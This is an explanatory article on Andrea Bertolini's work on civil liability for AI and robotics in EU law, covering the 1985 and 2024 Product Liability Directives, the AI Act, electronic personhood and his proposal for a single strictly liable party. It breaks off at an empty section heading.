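# Andrea Bertolini on civil liability for AI and robotics in EU law

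## Bertolini and the EU debate on who pays when AI causes harm

Andrea Bertolini is an Italian scholar of private law who works on civil liability for robots and artificial intelligence. Civil liability is the duty to compensate someone for harm, as distinct from criminal punishment or a regulator's fine. In his 2020 and 2025 studies for the European Parliament, Bertolini argues that the party best placed to manage a system's risks should pay when the system hurts someone, even if that party did nothing wrong.

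Bertolini is an associate professor at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna, a university in Pisa, and directs EURA, a centre on the regulation of robotics and AI that the European Commission used to fund. According to Robohub, a robotics website, he earned a doctorate at Sant'Anna and a master's degree at Yale, and is allowed to practise law in Italy and New York. His work draws on law and economics, which judges legal rules by the incentives and costs they create.

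Bertolini wrote an early article, *Robots as Products* (2013), as a postdoctoral researcher on RoboLaw, an EU-funded research project. He argued that robots are objects, that the law can treat them as products, and that the search for a single definition of "robot" is pointless. He later wrote two studies at the request of the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, both titled *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2020 and 2025). Each carries a notice that the opinions are the author's own and do not necessarily represent Parliament's position. Between the two studies, he published an article, *Artificial Intelligence does not exist!* (2022), and a book in Italian, *Intelligenza Artificiale e responsabilità civile* (2024).

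### A robot leaves the factory

In *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), the European Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies imagined a robot that carries heavy parts around a factory. Its sensors malfunction, and it drives out into the street and hits a passer-by.

Under fault-based liability, the general rule in every member state, the passer-by gets compensation only if the factory or someone on its staff fell short of a required standard of conduct, for example by skipping maintenance. The victim normally has to prove this, and loses if the court remains unsure. Under strict liability, the factory pays even if it was careful, because it ran the machine and profited from it, though narrow defences such as force majeure (an extraordinary outside event) may remain.

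Even under strict liability, a victim must still prove who or what caused the harm. If a factory's robot hits a passer-by, the cause may be a sensor its maker built with a flaw or a bad update from a software supplier. If the law makes the factory liable for whatever its robot does, the passer-by need only prove that the robot hit her. If each company is liable only for its own part, she must find out which part failed, and with an opaque system that can cost more than her claim is worth. In his 2020 study, Bertolini predicted that this kind of proof would become ever more complex and costly, "if not impossible".

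Bertolini prefers EU regulations to directives because a regulation applies directly, in the same terms, in every member state. A directive sets a result and leaves each state to write it into national law, so victims of identical robot accidents in Munich and Lyon may have quite different prospects of compensation. His example is product liability, where he finds that German and French practices diverge widely under the same directive.

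### From liability first to compliance first

In February 2017 Parliament adopted a resolution on robotics, based on a report by the MEP Mady Delvaux-Stehres. It asked the Commission for binding law on liability, with strict or risk-based liability for those who control and benefit from robots, compulsory insurance, and a fund for victims who could find no liable party. Ethical standards would stay voluntary. The Commission also kept ethics and liability separate in April 2018, when it announced one expert group to draft ethical guidelines and another to examine liability. The ethics group published its guidelines in April 2019. The liability group published its report on 21 November 2019, as the law firm blog Inside Privacy reported at the time, and recommended strict liability for the operators of some technologies. In October 2020 Parliament turned much of the group's advice into a draft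 regulation.

By then a new Commission under Ursula von der Leyen had taken office, and in April 2021 it proposed the AI Act. The Act sorts AI systems by risk. For high-risk systems it requires, among other things, technical documentation, an assessment before sale and monitoring afterwards. It contains no rules on compensation. The Commission proposed those in two directives in September 2022. The AI Act and one of the directives, a new Product Liability Directive, became law in 2024. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the other, the AI Liability Directive.

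Bertolini calls this sequence "a great reversal" because the EU began with binding liability rules and voluntary ethics, and ended with binding compliance duties and liability postponed. This is hard to dispute as an account of the agenda, but the starting point was softer than "reversal" suggests. Parliament's texts of 2017 and 2020 were non-binding requests to the Commission, which has a near-monopoly on proposing EU laws. Bertolini himself records that in two 2018 documents the Commission still considered the old product liability rules broadly adequate. The 2024 Directive is also binding liability law, and it now covers software.

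He also suspects that industry got a poor bargain. He puts the cost of complying with the AI Act at an average of €400,000 per company at the outset and €20,000 to €100,000 a year after that, but his sources date from 2021 and 2022, when the Act was still a draft. He argues that compliance with liability rules cannot raise costs, because a company pays only for damage it causes. That is true for society as a whole, since the passer-by's broken leg costs the same whoever pays for it, but costs do rise for the factory, which used to pay nothing. Bertolini more or less grants this when he adds that weak liability rules save companies money only by keeping victims out of court. He writes that any benefit of the change of course to European industry or consumers is "to be proven".

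### Why a legal gap proves nothing

Bertolini thinks the need for new AI laws can't be decided by pointing to a gap in existing ones, as supporters of new laws often do. If someone invented a time machine overnight and a traveller got hurt the next day, no country would have a statute on time travel. The traveller would still have some protection, because a judge could decide the case under the general fault-based rules that every member state has.

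Opponents of new legislation make the opposite mistake when they infer that no new rule is needed because some existing rule always applies. The judge in the time-travel case will reach a result, but no one can predict it, and a judge in another country may reach a different one. Insurers charge for that uncertainty, and customers end up paying.

So Bertolini asks whether a new law would prevent fragmentation and whether it would work better than existing law, instead of asking about gaps. Fragmentation occurs when member states develop different liability rules or interpret the same rule differently. Courts in different countries still understand fault and causation differently, even after decades of academic work on common European principles. National parliaments have also begun to act alone. Germany passed a law on automated driving in 2021, and Italy's parliament was examining a general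 AI bill while Bertolini was writing. He expects such laws to be very hard to undo once courts and companies have adapted to them.

This is a forecast, and a narrow German statute and an Italian bill are weak evidence for it. He has better evidence from product liability, where national practice has diverged for decades under one directive. But he concedes that these national differences are no greater today than before the EU legislated in 1985.

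Bertolini uses "efficiency" to mean how well a rule achieves its purpose, which he sees as first of all compensation. A clear rule spares victims a lawsuit. It also makes losses predictable enough for the liable party to insure against and include in the price, so the people who benefit from a technology share the cost of its accidents. By the same test, he would rather have no EU rule than one with a vague scope that conflicts with national law.

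His two tests are in some tension. He warns about fragmentation because he thinks liability rules shape product design as much as safety regulation does, so different national rules could lead to different products. Yet in explaining why compensation should come first, he doubts that liability has any clear, measurable deterrent effect. Both claims can be true only if liability has more effect on which products companies choose to sell than on how safe they make each one.

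### Electronic persons

In its 2017 resolution, Parliament asked the Commission to explore whether, in the long run, the most sophisticated autonomous robots should become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The passage drew heavy criticism, including an open letter from AI and robotics experts.

Bertolini thinks the critics attacked Parliament for a claim it had not made, that a machine can be a moral agent. He rejects that claim as firmly as they do. In 2013 he had already distinguished strong autonomy, which involves self-awareness and free will, from weak autonomy, which concerns how a machine's control system works. A machine with only weak autonomy is not a new party that the law can hold responsible.

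Legal personality can also be a purely technical device, as it is for companies. The law treats a company as a "person" because this is a convenient way to separate the business's assets from its owners' and give creditors someone to sue. In his 2020 study, Bertolini described when a class of machines might benefit from the same treatment. One case is a service that many firms provide together, where isolating each firm's responsibility is nearly impossible. Another is a technology whose backers lawmakers want to identify through a public register. He does not rule out ever granting machines this status, but he thinks other legal tools, above all strict liability with insurance, work better for almost all existing applications.

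The Expert Group reached the same practical conclusion using the example of a driverless car. If the car were itself liable for its accidents, somebody would have to give it money or pay its insurance premiums. If the money ran out, victims would seek compensation from whoever benefited from the car. If there was always enough money, the car's legal personality would be a formality.

In a box of key findings in the 2025 study, Bertolini wrongly writes that the experts of 2019 proposed electronic personhood. Their eighth finding was that autonomous systems do not need legal personality for the purposes of liability. Bertolini describes their position correctly in his main text, where he cites their report as evidence that the idea was dismissed early.

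### One rule for every kind of AI

Technology neutrality is the principle that a law should apply in the same way whatever technology is involved. Bertolini attacks it in his most combative article, *Artificial Intelligence does not exist!* He writes in the abstract that the law now regulates toothbrushes, cars, capital markets and the medical profession separately, and that nobody has explained why that should change because all of them may come to use AI.

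The article appeared in Spanish in 2025 as *¡La inteligencia artificial no existe!*, and its argument begins with the label "AI". Spam filters, machine translation and search engines all counted as AI until people got used to them. The technologies now called AI share no technical trait that would justify a common rule. Driverless cars have a body, unlike trading algorithms. Exoskeletons move with their wearers and are not autonomous at all. Only some systems learn from experience.

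The deeper objection to a single liability rule for AI is that it would unintentionally override the different incentives legislators chose for each field. Bertolini compares two Italian examples. A 2017 law requires patients who sue a doctor employed by a hospital to prove their case, because the legislature wanted fewer such suits. Car owners have very few defences, because the aim there is to compensate the victim. Both rules are deliberate choices, though Bertolini dislikes the medical one because he thinks it encourages defensive medicine.

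Bertolini gives the example of a radiologist who uses software to filter out healthy scans. The software wrongly marks a scan as healthy, so the doctor never looks at it. Under the general AI rules that Parliament drafted in 2020, the doctor could count as an operator and would then face stricter liability than a colleague who reads every image unaided. Making the doctor check all the scans would defeat the purpose of the software. A sensible doctor might therefore decide not to use the software, even if it would catch more tumours overall.

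Bertolini would therefore regulate one class of applications at a time, and only where a class raises a real problem. His examples in the article do not include language models. These partly support his approach, since the same model can summarise a patient's file and draft a contract, and the law already treats medical and legal mistakes differently. But they also complicate it, because a general-purpose model belongs to no single class. The 2020 study offers the start of an answer, since Bertolini notes there that facial recognition raises different issues when it is used to unlock a phone than when it is used for mass surveillance. Sorting by use works for a hospital that deploys a model, but it helps less with the company that trained the model and sells it to both hospitals and law firms.

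There is also a good case for general rules. The Expert Group agreed with Bertolini that no single solution could fit every technology, but it also held that comparable risks call for similar liability rules, because people hurt by similar dangers deserve similar treatment. Its example was a surgical robot that injures a patient through a malfunction nobody could have foreseen. If the hospital would have to pay for a human surgeon's comparable misconduct, it seems arbitrary that it should not pay for the robot's malfunction. A general principle covers that patient without a statute on surgical robots. Bertolini and Francesca Episcopo, a fellow private lawyer in Pisa, replied to the experts in 2021, objecting among other things that they had grouped together things that were too different.

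General rules also apply from the first day, before any legislator has noticed the new machine. Bertolini's injured time traveller depends on this. He admits that his method requires more of lawmakers, and suggests that a standing expert group or agency could watch for technologies that need attention. That would shorten the wait for a dedicated rule but not eliminate it.

His argument is strong against a single liability rule for everything called AI, but weaker against a general rule limited to serious risks. In 2020 Bertolini called distinctions based on anticipated risk "insufficient and unnecessary", partly because nobody had the data to calculate the risks, but in 2025 he recommended strict liability for high-risk AI systems. The AI Act had by then written that category into EU law, and it includes both medical devices and recruitment software.

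## The Product Liability Directive in its 1985 and 2024 versions

When the EU began to debate liability for robots, it already had a liability law that covered almost every kind of product. That law, the 1985 directive, makes producers pay for harm caused by defects in their products, even if they were careful. A new directive, adopted in 2024, replaces it for products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Bertolini thinks the old directive failed victims and that the new one keeps most of its flaws.

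### What the victim has to prove

Suppose the passer-by hit by the factory's robot sues the robot's manufacturer. Under Article 4 of the 1985 Directive, she must prove that she suffered damage, that the robot had a defect, and that the defect caused the damage. She does not have to prove that anyone at the manufacturer was careless.

Under Article 6, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, given how the producer presented it, how people could reasonably be expected to use it and when it went on sale. Bertolini gives the example of a computer that will not switch on. Sales law requires the seller to repair or replace it, but it is not defective under the directive because it hurts nobody.

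The directive covers death, personal injury and damage to private property above €500. The victim has three years to sue, and she loses her rights ten years after the producer put the product into circulation.

### How fault comes back in

Bertolini sides with the Italian scholars and courts who regard this liability as only half strict. One reason is the development-risk defence in Article 7(e). A producer escapes liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when the product went on sale. He objects that the victim is no more to blame for an undiscoverable defect than the producer, who profited from the product and could have insured against the loss.

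However, the defence depends on what science could have discovered, so a careful producer is still liable for a defect that the best available knowledge would have revealed. The defence also rarely decides cases. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (2018) lists why courts rejected about 320 claims, and the defence was the reason in 12 of them. Finland and Luxembourg had abolished it for all products, and France, Hungary and Spain for some, yet the Commission found no remarkable differences between these countries and the rest.

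Scholars still disagree about the development risk defence. The Fondazione Rosselli, a research institute in Turin, warned in a study for the Commission that removing the defence could reduce radical innovation. Borghetti, a professor of private law in Paris, wanted lawmakers to reconsider it so that the new directive would be more than "mere poster legislation". The defence could matter more for AI, because a producer can plausibly argue that nobody could have foreseen what a system would learn after it was sold.

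Bertolini's other reason, the definition of a defect, is stronger. A judge decides how safe a robot should have been by comparing it with a better robot, much as a judge in a negligence case compares the defendant with a careful person. In *Relevance of Risk-benefit for Assessing Defectiveness of a Product*, Santos Silva, Fairgrieve and colleagues compared thirteen European legal systems on whether courts should look only at safety or also weigh a product's risks against its benefits. A court that weighs both comes close to asking whether the designer made a reasonable choice.

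The liability really is strict for one-off manufacturing errors. If one robot in a thousand leaves the assembly line with a loose sensor, buyers could expect it to work like the other 999, and the maker pays however good its quality control was. Software seldom fails like this because every copy is the same, so most disputes about AI will be about design, where the test of defect is closest to fault.

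### The 798 cases

Bertolini's evidence that the directive failed victims comes from a study by the consultancy Ernst & Young and two partners, which the Commission used for its 2018 evaluation. The consultants found 798 product liability claims in national courts between 2000 and 2016, in what Bertolini says were 25 member states. He compares that total with the roughly 30,000 judgments that Italy's highest civil and criminal court issues every year. He adds that courts decided about 20% of the cases under other rules, such as contract law, and that victims won no more than 60%.

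The success rate of 59.6% is correct, since victims won 476 of the 798 claims. The total is much less reliable, because local lawyers searched whatever databases their country had, and the main French ones left out first-instance decisions. The European Commission itself warned that the total underestimates the real number of claims.

It also leaves out settlements. The Commission estimated that the parties settled 46% of claims by direct negotiation and took 32% to court, and that most of the rest went to mediation or arbitration. If 798 were the true number of court cases, these shares would imply about 2,500 claims in all. That would still be few for 17 years across most of Europe. The shares are uncertain too, because settlements are often confidential.

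The success rate is weak evidence of how well the directive protects victims. Only cases the parties could not settle reach judgment, and people with weak or small claims may never have sued. The Commission suggested that producers "fear" the directive and prefer to settle, while Bertolini sees a law that victims can hardly use. The figures are consistent with both readings. Choosing between them would require knowing how many injured people never claimed, and nobody counted them.

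Victims lost 102 cases because they could not prove the defect and 67 because they could not prove that it caused the damage. Together, these cases make up 53% of all rejections, which supports Bertolini's view that proof is the main obstacle.

None of this evidence is about AI. The consultants found only one case on new technology, a Bulgarian claim for about €800 over data lost from a faulty hard disk. The claim failed because the claimant could not prove that the data had been on the disk.

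The directive also excludes damage to the defective product itself. Bertolini illustrates this with a 2016 decision by Italy's Court of Cassation. A camper van worth more than €70,000 caught fire because of a defect, and the owner could claim only for the belongings inside. Bertolini expects the same problem with driverless cars. If a car's software steers it into a guard rail, the car is probably the most valuable thing damaged, so its owner has little reason to sue the manufacturer. The owner may still have a contract claim against the seller, and the exclusion does not affect an injured pedestrian's claim.

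### Does liability make products safer?

Bertolini doubts that liability deters effectively, partly because he thinks reputation works better. When two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed because of a design defect, investors punished the company long before any court could. This shows that a damaged reputation is costly, but not that the fear of damage prevents accidents, since Boeing had the same reputation to lose before the crashes.

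Bertolini's main empirical evidence comes from the American light aircraft industry. He writes that lawsuits threatened the industry's survival before 1992, that manufacturers then obtained an exemption from all product liability rules, and that the number of accidents was unchanged 20 years later. His source is *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), a paper by the American economists Helland and Tabarrok.

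He gets the law and the result wrong. The U.S. Congress passed the *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994* two years later than his account implies, and the Act protects manufacturers only from claims over aircraft more than 18 years old. According to AVweb's *GARA*, a summary on an aviation news site, the Act covers only aircraft with fewer than 20 passengers and makes exceptions for manufacturers that misled the aviation regulator and for victims who were not on board.

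In the working-paper version of their study, Helland and Tabarrok (2008) also estimated that the probability of an accident fell by about 11% once an aircraft's owner could no longer sue the manufacturer. Tabarrok (2013), in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*, gave the published paper's estimate as 13.6%.

The explanation is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss. In the economists' model, the manufacturer pays a share s of the loss from an accident and the owner bears the rest. Each spends money on safety until another dollar would save less than a dollar of their own expected loss. When s = 1, the manufacturer takes the right amount of care but the owner has no financial reason to take any, and the reverse is true when s = 0. In general, reducing the manufacturer's liability should therefore make owners more careful and manufacturers less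 careful, so the effect on accidents is unpredictable.

The 1994 Act let the economists study owners' behavior separately from manufacturers'. By the time an aircraft turns 18, its manufacturer can no longer change how safely it was designed and built, but owners and pilots can still change how they fly. They retired old aircraft sooner and flew less at night, and more of them wore seat belts and filed flight plans.

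The paper can't show whether liability makes manufacturers more careful, because its method holds their behaviour constant. Manufacturers also remained liable for the first 18 years of every new aircraft, so they still had a legal reason to design it well.

Nelson and Drews (2008) found in *Strict Product Liability and Safety* that liability costs affected safety through the aircraft market. Manufacturers' liability costs rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, which cut sales of new light aircraft by 90%. Pilots kept flying older aircraft, and the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25–35% between 1981 and 2000. Other pilots bought homebuilt planes, which crash more often.

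This contradicts Bertolini's claim that liability has no measurable effect on safety, but it supports his view that liability rules shape which products get built. He and the economist Massimo Riccaboni called this a "technology-selection effect" in a 2020 article on automated driving. American liability law kept people flying old aeroplanes, and a costly liability rule for driverless cars could likewise keep people in ordinary cars for longer, even if the driverless ones were safer.

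Bertolini also points out that Americans bring tens of thousands of product liability cases a year and Europeans very few, although European products are not obviously safer or more dangerous than American ones. But many manufacturers sell the same products on both continents, so if American lawsuits led a company to build a safer car, European drivers would get it too. The comparison therefore can't show whether lawsuits deter manufacturers from selling unsafe products.

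His case for strict liability doesn't depend on this claim. If liability does make manufacturers more careful, that is a further reason to impose it. The aircraft evidence is more of a warning about victims who can prevent their own accidents, such as pilots, than about passers-by, who have little control over whether a robot hits them.

### What the 2024 Directive changes

In the text it adopted in March 2024, the European Parliament (2024) acknowledged that new technologies had made the meaning of "product" uncertain and that injured people had difficulty obtaining compensation. The new directive states that software is a product. Courts judging whether a product is defective must now also consider its ability to keep learning after sale and the effect of other systems connected to it.

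The most important changes in the 2024 directive concern evidence. If a person harmed by a robot can present a plausible case, Article 9 lets her ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose the evidence she needs, such as the robot's logs. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets.

Article 10 keeps the burden of proof on the victim but adds rebuttable presumptions, which means that the court accepts a fact as proved unless the manufacturer disproves it. The court presumes a defect if:

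- the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as ordered;
- the product breaks mandatory safety requirements; or
- the product obviously malfunctions in normal use.

The court also presumes that a defect caused the damage if such a defect typically causes that kind of damage. Under Article 10(4), the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that what she alleges is likely.

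These rules should help the passer-by a good deal, since she might win without learning which sensor failed. A parts-carrying robot that leaves its factory and drives into the street has obviously malfunctioned, and one would expect such a malfunction to cause collisions with people.

Bertolini doubts that the 2024 directive's disclosure rules and presumptions will help many victims. A claimant may need technical knowledge even to make a plausible case for disclosure, and a manufacturer can respond to a disclosure order with more documents than she can review. He expects the presumption that a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety requirements to matter little, because engineers normally follow those requirements.

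His main objection is to Article 10(4), which leaves judges to decide when difficulty is excessive, what counts as technical complexity and what counts as likely. A generous judge could make a manufacturer pay when the victim has proved little more than her injury, in a case that a stricter judge would reject. Victims and manufacturers therefore could not tell whether suing was worthwhile or how much insurance to buy.

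This is a fair criticism of the drafting, but it weakens his claim that the reform does little for victims, since some victims will be better off if some judges are very generous. Bertolini also says that the presumptions mostly codify what courts in many countries already did, but the directive obliges courts that did not use them to start, which should narrow national differences. The Court of Justice can narrow them further when it interprets the new terms.

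Gerhard Wagner, a German scholar of tort law, is more favourable to the reform than Bertolini. Bertolini holds that the directive consolidates case law without changing the structure of liability, and he cites Wagner's 2024 article in the *Journal of European Tort Law* as the alternative view. At least one change is hard to describe as consolidation. Under the 1985 Directive, a producer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. Under the new directive, a manufacturer that still controls a product, for example through software updates, can also be liable for defects that appear later. For AI systems that change after sale, this matters more than the wording of the presumptions.

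### The missed lesion

The new directive still defines a defect as a lack of safety, and Bertolini thinks this leaves out many of the ways AI causes harm. An MRI scanner that short-circuits and burns a patient is unsafe, but if diagnostic software overlooks a lesion in the scan, he calls that poor performance, which the directive does not cover unless a court stretches the definition.

The distinction is less clear than he makes it. A pacemaker that stops working is dangerous because it performs poorly. The European Commission reports that the Court of Justice allowed courts to treat a pacemaker as defective when others from the same production series had a potential defect, without proof that the individual device was faulty. Diagnostic software also seems to be a product that people rely on to protect them from harm.

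It is harder to say how many lesions the software may miss. No software finds them all, and a program that misses 3% may still do better than the radiologist who used to read the scans. A court would have to decide what accuracy patients are entitled to expect, and the directive sets no figure. Even if the directive covers such cases, which Bertolini denies, he is right that their outcomes will be unpredictable.

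The directive also applies only to products, not services. A patient harmed by a hospital's software can sue the software's producer under the directive, but she would have to sue the hospital under national law.

### A small claim

Bertolini argued in 2020 that the 1985 Directive worked only for claims large enough to justify an expensive lawsuit, and that automation would produce many smaller claims. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the passer-by claims €8,000, needs €6,000 of expert evidence and has a 60% chance of winning.

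If each side bears its own costs, she can expect to recover 0.6 × €8,000 = €4,800 and will spend €6,000. She would probably win, but she can expect to lose €1,200 overall, so she should not sue.

If the loser pays both sides' costs, the answer depends on what the manufacturer spends. If it also spends €6,000, she has a 60% chance of gaining €8,000 and a 40% chance of losing €12,000. On average she breaks even, but few people would risk their own savings on that gamble.

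The 2024 Directive might change the result of this calculation. If a presumption raises her chance of winning to 80%, suing becomes worthwhile under either rule. If a dispute over disclosure also adds €1,000 to each side's costs, suing is worthwhile only under the loser-pays rule.

| Chance of winning | Costs of each side | Expected result, each side bears its own costs | Expected result, loser pays |
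|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | €6,000 | −€1,200 | €0 |
| 80% | €6,000 | +€400 | +€4,000 |
| 80% | €7,000 | −€600 | +€3,600 |

European courts usually order at least partial reimbursement of a successful claimant's costs, according to the European Commission, so most real cases fall between the last two columns. Bertolini's warning that disclosure could make lawsuits more expensive is therefore serious, but in some cases the better chance of winning still outweighs the higher costs.

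Class actions would change the figures more than either reform. If 100 people were harmed by the same software flaw and split the cost of one expert report, each would pay €60. Bertolini agrees that class actions should play a prominent part in product liability.

### The position in December 2026

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new directive into national law. The 1985 rules continue to apply to products that were on the market by then, so courts will use both directives for years.

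ECIPE's *Collective Action in the Netherlands*, a think-tank paper commissioned by a business coalition, describes the Netherlands as the first EU country to transpose the directive. The Dutch government had started early, but had then only published a draft bill for consultation. In a state that misses the deadline, victims will have to rely on the old national rules for the time being, because a claimant cannot invoke a directive directly against a private company. Judges must still interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can.

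## Bertolini's proposal to hold one party strictly liable

Under both product liability directives, an injured person must still prove that the product was defective, even if presumptions now make this easier. Bertolini would drop that requirement for technologies that need new rules. The law would name one party in advance to compensate anyone the technology injured. He calls this a risk-management approach, and the victim's single defendant a one-stop shop.

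### How the approach works

Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics presented risk management and strict liability as alternatives. Bertolini combines them: he uses risk management to choose who pays, and then makes that party strictly liable. In his 2020 study the approach works as follows:

1. Lawmakers choose a class of applications with similar technology and similar legal problems. Drones and driverless cars both move through public space, but he separates them because their users, accidents and markets differ.
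2. They check how existing law treats that class. If victims already get compensation easily, they leave the law alone.
3. Otherwise they look for the party best able to identify the risk, reduce it and manage its cost, for example through insurance.
4. They make that party strictly liable, or even absolutely liable, which means that it has no defences at all.
5. The liable party reclaims money from others who contributed to the harm, and recovers the rest through its prices.

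Bertolini gives the example of a partly automated car that hits a pedestrian on a zebra crossing. The cause might be the car's software, the driver's decision to rely on it, the internet connection or the "smart" road. The pedestrian could sue the owner, the driver, the manufacturer, the internet provider, the road's operator or a company that rents out the car. If she sues only one, the court may decide that another was responsible, but suing all six may cost more than she can hope to win. If the law makes the manufacturer alone strictly liable, she needs to prove only that the car injured her.

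Bertolini models his proposal on EU consumer sales law. Someone who buys a faulty washing machine takes it back to the shop, which must repair it, replace it or refund the price. The shop can then reclaim its loss from the manufacturer. Bertolini thinks this works very well. The precedent is limited, though, because the buyer has a contract with the shop, and the shop seldom risks more than the price of the machine. A pedestrian hit by a car has no such contract, and her injuries may cost far more than the car.

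The shop also fits Bertolini's test badly, since it has almost no control over how safe the machine is. It is a useful defendant because it is easy for the buyer to find and can deal with the manufacturer. The party that controls a risk is often not the one able to pay for it, and his criteria do not settle which matters more. His list of suitable defendants for five technologies uses "and/or" in three entries instead of naming a single party.

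Recourse doesn't remove causal uncertainty either. The manufacturer that has paid the pedestrian must still find out whether the software or the internet connection failed. But unlike the pedestrian, it has engineers and can agree in advance with its suppliers how to divide such losses.

### Insuring the risk

Suppose, using invented figures, that 100,000 driverless vehicles of one type cause 50 accidents a year, at €40,000 each. The total loss is 50 × €40,000 = €2 million a year, or €20 per vehicle. If the manufacturer is liable for the full amount, it can buy insurance and charge customers about €20 more per vehicle each year, plus the insurer's expenses.

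Bertolini argues that a rule with several possible defendants makes insurance more expensive, because each of them must insure against the same accident. Expected compensation stays at €20 per vehicle, since each victim collects only once, but every policy adds its own administrative costs. If those are €5 per policy, the total is €25 per vehicle with one policy and €35 with three. Insurers may also charge extra because they do not know which of them will have to pay.

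The calculation works less well for a rare device. With 100 vehicles and the same accident rate, the expected loss is still €20 per vehicle, but the insurer collects only €2,000 a year, so one accident would use up 20 years of premiums. The insurer also has to know the accident rate. If it cannot tell whether to expect 50 or 500 accidents among the 100,000 vehicles, the right premium could be anything from €20 to €200.

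For these reasons Bertolini would not make insurance compulsory for every technology. Where insurers cannot price a risk, he suggests a compensation fund, financed by public money or by fees on producers, service providers or users, and usually with a limit on payouts. Software makes insurance harder still, because insurance works best when accidents happen independently, and one bad update can make thousands of vehicles fail on the same day.

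### Robots, cars, hospitals and drones

The 2020 study applies the approach to four technologies and reaches a different result for each.

| Technology | Verdict on existing law | Who should answer to the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | Adequate | The employer, as now |
| Automated driving | Inadequate, reform urgent | The manufacturer or the owner |
| Medical diagnosis systems | Inadequate, reform urgent | The hospital, or the system's producer or provider, but not the doctor |
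| Drones | Partly adequate, reform useful | The operator, or the owner if the use is not commercial |

Bertolini uses industrial robots as an example of a field where lawmakers should do nothing. An injured worker gets compensation through social security or from the employer, even if the worker or a colleague was careless. The employer can then pursue the manufacturer or the firm that installed the robot, and both sides can afford experts.

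This is much less help to the passer-by whom the factory's robot hits in the street. Bertolini gives outsiders one sentence, noting that national liability rules may allow them to claim compensation. Her chances would therefore depend on which country she was in.

Bertolini argues that compulsory insurance is not enough while it remains unclear who is liable for what. EU law already requires car owners to have liability insurance and lets victims claim directly from the insurer, but the insurer pays only if its customer is liable. That depends on the member state, since some hold drivers or owners strictly liable and others require fault.

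Bertolini wants an EU law that names either the manufacturer or the owner as the liable party, but he does not say which. He thinks the choice may make little difference to who finally pays, because a manufacturer would pass its insurance costs on to buyers. But it could affect whether companies build cars with no human driver or cars in which automation is optional. That is a large question to leave open, especially since he thinks cars are the case that most urgently needs a single defendant.

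In medicine, a patient can currently sue a doctor either for following a wrong diagnosis from software or for rejecting a correct one. Bertolini expects doctors to respond to this risk by ordering unnecessary tests, so he would protect them by moving liability to the hospital or the company behind the software.

Strict liability for the software alone could discourage hospitals from using it. Suppose software would miss the tumours of 30 patients in 1,000, and doctors would miss those of 50, ten of them through carelessness. If a hospital were strictly liable for its software's errors but liable for its doctors' errors only when they were at fault, it would face 30 claims with the software and ten without it. It would have a financial reason to keep relying on doctors, even though they miss more tumours. Bertolini also mentions "enterprise liability", under which an organisation answers for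 the harm its service causes. This would avoid the problem if it covered both human and software errors.

Bertolini departs from the one-stop shop in his proposals for drones. For leisure flights, he would hold the owner liable, "either alone or jointly and severally with the operator", because victims may find the owner more easily. He also wants a fund for victims of uninsured or unidentifiable drones, like the funds that already exist for road accidents.

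### The quarrel with the 2019 experts

In 2019 the Commission's Expert Group divided technologies by risk. It wanted strict liability for those that operate in public places and typically cause significant harm. For the rest, users would be liable only if they failed to choose, operate, monitor or maintain the technology with care.

Bertolini and Episcopo (2021), in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, objected that this test gives no usable dividing line. The experts said significance depends on how often harm occurs and how severe it is, but they set no threshold for either. New technologies also have little accident data. An operator might therefore learn only in court whether it was strictly liable.

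The two authors also found the experts' examples arbitrary. The experts thought smart-home devices would usually not need strict liability, but such a device could burn down a house and kill the guests inside. Trading software can cause severe losses even though it doesn't move. If a mobile factory robot counted as high-risk because it moves, companies might buy fixed robots for purely legal reasons.

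These examples show that location and movement are poor measures of danger, but not that danger is irrelevant. Bertolini and Episcopo argue more convincingly that small losses deserve compensation too, because strict liability reserved for severe harm does little for claims too small to justify a lawsuit.

Their other main complaint is that the experts added a defendant without removing one. The producer would stay liable under product liability law, and the operator would also be liable. After a crash, the victim might have to choose between the car's manufacturer, its owner, its driver and the company that runs the traffic system. The experts tried to limit this by proposing that, where there were several operators, the one with more control over the risk would be strictly liable. But the victim would then have to work out which operator that was.

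### Parliament's draft regulation

Parliament's draft of October 2020 also distinguished high-risk systems from others, but it would have listed the high-risk ones in the law. That answers much of the complaint about uncertainty, as Bertolini and Episcopo partly recognised. They still thought it unclear which of the remaining systems counted as AI.

The draft would have made operators of high-risk systems strictly liable, with force majeure as their only defence, and required them to carry insurance. Bertolini explains that operators of other systems would have been liable unless they proved they had taken all reasonable measures to prevent the harm, including choosing a suitable system, using it correctly and monitoring it.

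"Operator" covered two kinds of party. The front-end operator had some control over the system's risk and benefited from its use, as the factory does with its robot. The back-end operator had a continuing influence on the system, as a company that supplies its data or support may have. If an accident involved several operators, they were jointly and severally liable, so the victim could claim the whole sum from any of them.

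Under joint and several liability, the pedestrian no longer has to know which operator caused the accident, and Bertolini and Episcopo grant that this could simplify her lawsuit. But they expect victims to sue the weaker party, such as a car's owner instead of its manufacturer, and the owner may lack the money or the motive to pursue anyone else. In 2025 Bertolini still considered the rule an insufficient solution to causal uncertainty.

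Bertolini's objection is mostly about who ends up paying. If every operator is strictly liable and insured, the pedestrian can recover in full from any of them, and Bertolini himself says that compensation comes first. Compulsory insurance also reduces the concern about the weak owner, since an insurer that has paid out has good reason to pursue the manufacturer. The remaining problems are the cost of several policies for one accident and disputes about who counts as an operator.

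Bertolini raised that last problem in July 2020, when he criticised an earlier committee draft. The draft used the term "deployer" for whoever decides to use a system, controls its risk and benefits from it, which in a hospital could mean the doctor. He also opposed a single limit on damages for all technologies, because a limit that suits a small drone could leave the victim of a driverless car accident badly undercompensated.

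### One operator or two

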